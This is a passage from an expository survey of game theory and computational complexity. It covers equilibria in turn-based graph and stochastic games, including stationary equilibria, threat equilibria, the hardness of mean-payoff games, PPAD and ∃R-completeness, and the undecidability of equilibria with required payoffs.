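- a reachability goal, to visit a target at least once;
- a safety goal, never to leave a given set of vertices;
- a simple Muller goal, which depends only on the set of vertices visited infinitely often. For every winning set, either all its subsets must also win or all its supersets must.

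Players may have different kinds of goal. Visiting a target infinitely often is a simple Muller goal, because a winning set still wins when vertices are added to it. The game with vertices a, b, c and d violates the condition, because Player 1 wins with {a, c, d} but not with its subset {a, d} or with all four vertices.

The players may have to randomise. Suppose players A, B, C, D, E and F stand in a circle in that order, and whoever holds the token passes it to a neighbour. Each of A, C and E wants the token to reach some player other than itself and its two neighbours. Each of B, D and F wants the token always to stay with itself and its two neighbours.

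No pure stationary profile is an equilibrium from every starting point. If A, C and E all pass the token clockwise, then B, D and F should each pass it back. But A could then win by passing it anticlockwise to F, who would pass it on to E.

Otherwise, two of these players pass the token to the same neighbour. Suppose A and C both pass it to B, while E passes it to F. F should pass it back to E. If D passes it to C, E can win by passing it to D. If D passes it to E, either A or C can win by changing direction, depending on where B sends it.

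If everyone instead passes the token left or right with equal probability, it visits everybody infinitely often, so A, C and E win and B, D and F lose. None of the losers can prevent this alone, because their neighbours will eventually pass the token away.

The general construction decides what happens at one part of the graph after another and records who wins from each decided vertex. It applies the following rules until every vertex is decided:

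1. If a player can move to a decided vertex from which they win, fix that move.
2. If a player could move to a decided vertex from which they lose, and has another move available, delete the losing move.
3. If only one move remains and it leads to a decided vertex, fix it.
4. If no undecided vertex leads to a decided one, find a group of undecided vertices that the token can never leave and within which it can travel between any two vertices. Let every player in the group choose at random among the remaining moves.

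Rule 4 has one exception, which applies when a player loses under random play but could win by staying in a smaller set while the others randomise. The construction then fixes that player's moves within the set and looks for a new group. The other players may later have fewer moves available, but this cannot force the token out of the set.

Decided vertices stay stable whatever happens elsewhere, because any deleted move leads to a vertex where the deviator loses whatever strategy they use from there. The method takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the size of the game. Each player wins with probability 0 or 1. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, because past play either has already settled a player's result or does not affect what that player should do next.

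The construction may produce a poor equilibrium. Suppose player 1 can move the token to player 2 or to exit X, and player 2 can move it back to player 1 or to exit Y. Player 1 wins only at Y and player 2 only at X. The second rule deletes both exits, so the token circulates forever and both players lose. If player 1 chose X instead, player 2 would win and player 1 would be no worse off.

When every target and every unsafe vertex is terminal, pure stationary strategies are enough for an equilibrium. Alluwaym and colleagues leave open whether they are enough in general when all players have reachability goals, or all have safety goals. Adding chance moves makes the theorem false. Boros and Gurvich found a three-player reachability game with chance in 2003 that has no stationary equilibrium, and Hansen and Raskin later found a two-player safety game, also with chance and no stationary equilibrium.

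### What a threat equilibrium costs

Computing the 1997 equilibrium requires solving n zero-sum games. Computer scientists call these mean-payoff games when there are no chance moves. The basic question is whether the value from a given vertex is at least some number c.

This question belongs to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Here the proof is a pure stationary strategy that guarantees c. Once we fix this strategy, only the opponent has choices left, and we can find their best reply in polynomial time. A strategy for the opponent likewise proves a "no" answer, so the question also belongs to coNP, the corresponding class for "no" answers.

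The same argument works with chance moves, because pure stationary strategies are still optimal and linear programming finds the best reply. So it covers simple stochastic games, in which one player tries to reach a target, the other tries to prevent it, and chance decides some of the moves.

Short proofs do not provide a method for finding the strategies. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson asked whether mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time and gave an algorithm that is fast when the payoffs are small whole numbers, because its running time grows with the payoffs themselves rather than with their number of digits. Other algorithms use random choices to achieve subexponential expected time, and *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) improves the bound for one of them. Ohlmann wrote in *A symmetric recursive algorithm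 for mean-payoff games* (March 2026) that no subexponential algorithm without random choices was known.

That changed in the autumn, when an internal OpenAI model found quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, which appear in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Computing the threat equilibrium of a game without chance moves therefore takes at most quasipolynomial time. A typical quasipolynomial running time is n to the power log₂ n, which for n = 1,000 is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. Parity games already had a quasipolynomial algorithm, but Dorfman and Zwick (2026) note in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that the techniques behind it had brought little improvement for mean-payoff games. Whether a polynomial algorithm exists is still open.

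Hard examples may be rare. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives an algorithm for games whose payoffs have been changed slightly at random. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, both on average and with high probability. It looks for strategies that are optimal for all discount factors near 1. Liggett and Lippman's argument shows that these strategies are also optimal for average payoffs.

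### Values do not reveal the strategies

The threat equilibrium requires optimal strategies for both sides of every one-against-all game. With discounted payoffs, we can find these from the values by choosing an action in each state that attains the maximum or minimum in Shapley's equation, but with average payoffs, the values may not be enough to determine which actions are optimal.

Suppose player 1 owns vertex b and an opponent owns vertex a. At each vertex, the owner can stay, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0, or move to the other vertex, which gives player 1 a payoff of −1. Both vertices have value 0, so player 1 cannot choose between staying at b and moving by comparing values alone. But if player 1 always moves from b, the opponent can always move back, and player 1's average payoff is then −1.

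Knowing an optimal strategy for the opponent is not enough either. Staying at a forever is optimal for the opponent, and moving to a is one of player 1's best replies to that strategy, but it guarantees player 1 only −1.

Dorfman and Zwick prove that this difficulty is general. Finding optimal strategies when all the values are known is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch. Their proof starts with an arbitrary game and proceeds as follows:

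1. Construct a game in which every vertex has the highest value in the original game, without calculating that value.
2. Construct a second game in which every value is the negative of this number.
3. Combine the two into a game whose values are the averages of theirs, and hence all 0.
4. Use optimal strategies for the combined game to find the highest original value and some of the vertices that have it.
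5. Remove these vertices and repeat.

The combined game has value 0 everywhere, whatever the original game, so knowing its values does not help. Any fast method for finding strategies from values would therefore solve all mean-payoff games quickly.

Dorfman and Zwick also show that an optimal strategy for one side does not make the other side's easier to find. They take a game in which all values are 0 and let one player leave from any vertex that player controls for a payoff of 0. Leaving immediately is then optimal for that player, but knowing this does not help us find how the other player should play if the first player stays. So even if we know every strategy the players follow in the threat equilibrium, finding the punishments can still be hard.

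### Discounted games and cyclic equilibria

By Fink's theorem, every discounted turn-based game has a stationary equilibrium, but the players may have to randomise. In 2005, Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman studied two-player games in which they must randomise even though there are no chance moves. The following game, with discount factor 3/4, is an example.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Next state |
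|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | Send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 2 always keeps the move, player 1 prefers to send it, because this gives 9/4 instead of 1. If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send too, because this gives 9/7 instead of 1. If player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep, and if player 1 always keeps, player 2 prefers to keep. So no pair of pure stationary strategies is an equilibrium. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

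We can find the values of zero-sum games by backward induction from a distant final stage. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that such methods can fail to find a stationary equilibrium in other games, because the best actions never stop changing. In one such game, backward induction eventually repeats the same five-stage pattern.

| Stage of the cycle | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
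| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Keep | Send |
| 4 | Send | Send |
| 5 | Send | Keep |

Zinkevich and colleagues call such a pattern a cyclic equilibrium. Player 2 sends at stages 3 and 4 because player 1 will send at the next stage, which gives player 2 a payoff of 3. At every stage and in either state, the prescribed action is a best reply to the rest of the cycle. The pattern is therefore a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the players need to remember only the stage of the cycle.

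Yujia Jin, Vidya Muthukumar and Aaron Sidford proved in 2022 that finding a stationary equilibrium of a discounted turn-based game is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and one of its hardest problems is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem.

Equilibria with memory can be easier to compute, because the threat construction needs only the solutions of n discounted zero-sum games. Thomas Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that these games can be solved in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. Dorfman and Zwick note that no polynomial-time algorithm is known when the discount factor is part of the input. In the example, both players always keep the move, and each punishes the other for deviating. From state 1, this gives player 1 a payoff of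 1 and player 2 a payoff of 0.

### Deciding whether a stationary equilibrium exists

With average payoffs, a stationary equilibrium may not exist. Hansen and Sølvsten (2020) prove in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that deciding whether a game has one is complete for the class ∃R. A problem belongs to ∃R if we can translate it in polynomial time into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. It is complete if we can also translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. ∃R includes NP, and every problem in it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

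Stationary equilibria can be described by such systems of equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities with which the players choose their moves, and the inequalities ensure that no player can gain by deviating. To prove completeness, Hansen and Sølvsten also have to translate such systems into games, which they do by building games that carry out arithmetic.

In their construction, a probability x at one of player 1's vertices represents a number. Player 1 is indifferent between the moves there, but player 2 receives x on average and player 3 receives 1 − x. Elsewhere in the game, players 2 and 3 can each leave for that vertex. If neither does, player 1 continues with probability x′, which benefits player 2, or stops, which benefits player 3. Player 2 prefers to leave if x′ is less than x, and player 3 prefers to leave if x′ is greater than x. The construction requires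 a payoff for player 1 that is possible only if neither leaves, so x′ must equal x.

Players 4 and 5 then force player 1 to continue a second time with probability y, which represents another number. The probability of continuing both times is xy, which represents their product. Players 6 and 7 receive payoffs based on such products, and both are willing to stay only if a given polynomial equals zero. An equilibrium with the required payoffs therefore exists if and only if the equations have a solution.

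The construction relies on stationary strategies. With memory, player 1 could choose different probabilities at the same vertex depending on how play had reached it, so the vertex would no longer represent a single number.

These games contain no cycles, so backward induction quickly finds an equilibrium when no particular payoffs are required. To show that it is hard to decide whether a stationary equilibrium exists at all, Hansen and Sølvsten let the first three players leave for a part of the game that has no stationary equilibrium. The whole game then has one only if these players receive enough to stay. Seven players are enough for this hardness result if the game has chance moves, and 13 are enough if it does not. The same numbers are enough to show hardness for stationary subgame-perfect equilibria with payoff demands.

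### Approximate stationary equilibria

Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025), in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, make the problem easier by allowing small errors. They consider turn-based games with payoffs at terminal vertices and a required range for each player's payoff. If the game has an exact stationary equilibrium with payoffs in these ranges, their algorithm finds a stationary ε-equilibrium whose payoffs miss the ranges by at most ε.

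The algorithm guesses a profile and then checks each player's best reply. It belongs to the class FNP^NP, in which a computer may guess a solution and check it using a device that instantly solves any problem in NP. Membership in this class does not make the algorithm fast in practice. Asadi and colleagues prove that the approximate decision problem is still NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NP.

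The main obstacle is that the probabilities can be extremely small. In a five-player example, an exact equilibrium requires probabilities that are doubly exponentially small in the size of the game, such as 2 to the power −2ᵏ. For k = 10 this is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Writing it out in binary takes over 1,000 digits, but floating-point notation stores only the exponent, −1,024. Asadi and colleagues prove that the probabilities never need to be more than doubly exponentially small, and that rounding them in floating-point notation changes the payoffs only slightly. The algorithm can therefore work with short descriptions of the strategies.

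### Equilibria with required payoffs

The threat equilibrium can give every player a low payoff, so we may want to know whether a better one exists. Deciding this can be hard even when finding some equilibrium is easy. Littman and colleagues proved this for two players using a game like the following.

Chance selects one of several items of different values. Player 1 can give it to player 2 or pass. After a pass, player 2 can give it to player 1 or throw it away. In an equilibrium in which no item is ever wasted, each item always goes to the same player. Player 1 passes if player 2 would then give player 1 the item, and gives it away only if player 2 would throw it away after a pass. The two players can therefore receive equal expected payoffs without waste exactly if we can divide the items into two groups of equal total value. Deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete.

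Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak proved in 2011 that deciding whether some pure equilibrium meets given payoff bounds is NP-complete in mean-payoff games without chance moves. A short proof of a "yes" answer contains optimal strategies for the one-against-all games and a description of how often the play uses each move. With these, we can check that the averages are within the bounds and that no player's value ever exceeds their payoff. Brice proves that the problem is also NP-complete for pure subgame-perfect equilibria, using the players' updated demands instead of their values.

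If the players may use both memory and randomisation, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it for every game. Hansen and Sølvsten report that Ummels and Wojtczak proved this for 10 players with chance moves and 14 without, and that later work reduced the 10 to 5. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* shows that, in games with chance moves, the problem remains undecidable for pure strategies and even for strategies with finite memory. It also gives a game in which a particular player can win with probability 1 in equilibrium only if the strategies use infinite memory.

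The problem becomes decidable if we specify for each player whether they should win or lose with probability 1. For parity goals with a fixed number of priorities, it can then be solved in polynomial time. Brice also avoids undecidability by changing how players evaluate risk. The problem is NP-complete if every player cares only about the worst possible payoff, and can be solved in polynomial time if every player cares only about the best.

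Brice proves that with discounted payoffs, even in games without chance moves, deciding whether some equilibrium meets given payoff bounds is at least as hard as an unsolved problem. The problem is to decide, given a discount factor, two numbers and a target, whether we can choose one of the two numbers at every stage so that the discounted sum is exactly the target. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide this. For the equilibrium problem, an algorithm can eventually confirm that no equilibrium meets the bounds, but it may run forever if one does.

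The following table lists the main results for turn-based games.

| Question | Games | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is the value at least c? | Zero-sum, average payoffs | In NP and coNP; quasipolynomial algorithm found in 2026 |
| Find a threat equilibrium | Average payoffs, no chance moves | At most quasipolynomial |
| Find a stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium | Reachability, safety and simple Muller goals, no chance moves | Polynomial |
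| Find a stationary equilibrium | Discounted payoffs | PPAD-hard |
| Does a stationary equilibrium exist? | Average payoffs | ∃R-complete, with 7 players or, without chance moves, 13 |
| Does a stationary equilibrium meet payoff bounds? | Average payoffs | ∃R-complete, with the same numbers of players |
| The same question, with errors of up to ε | Payoffs at terminal vertices | NP-hard; solvable by guessing with an NP device |
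| Does a pure equilibrium meet payoff bounds? | Average payoffs, no chance moves | NP-complete |
| Does any equilibrium meet payoff bounds? | Average payoffs | Undecidable, with 5 players or, without chance moves, 14 |
| Does any equilibrium meet payoff bounds? | Discounted payoffs, no chance moves | Not known to be decidable |
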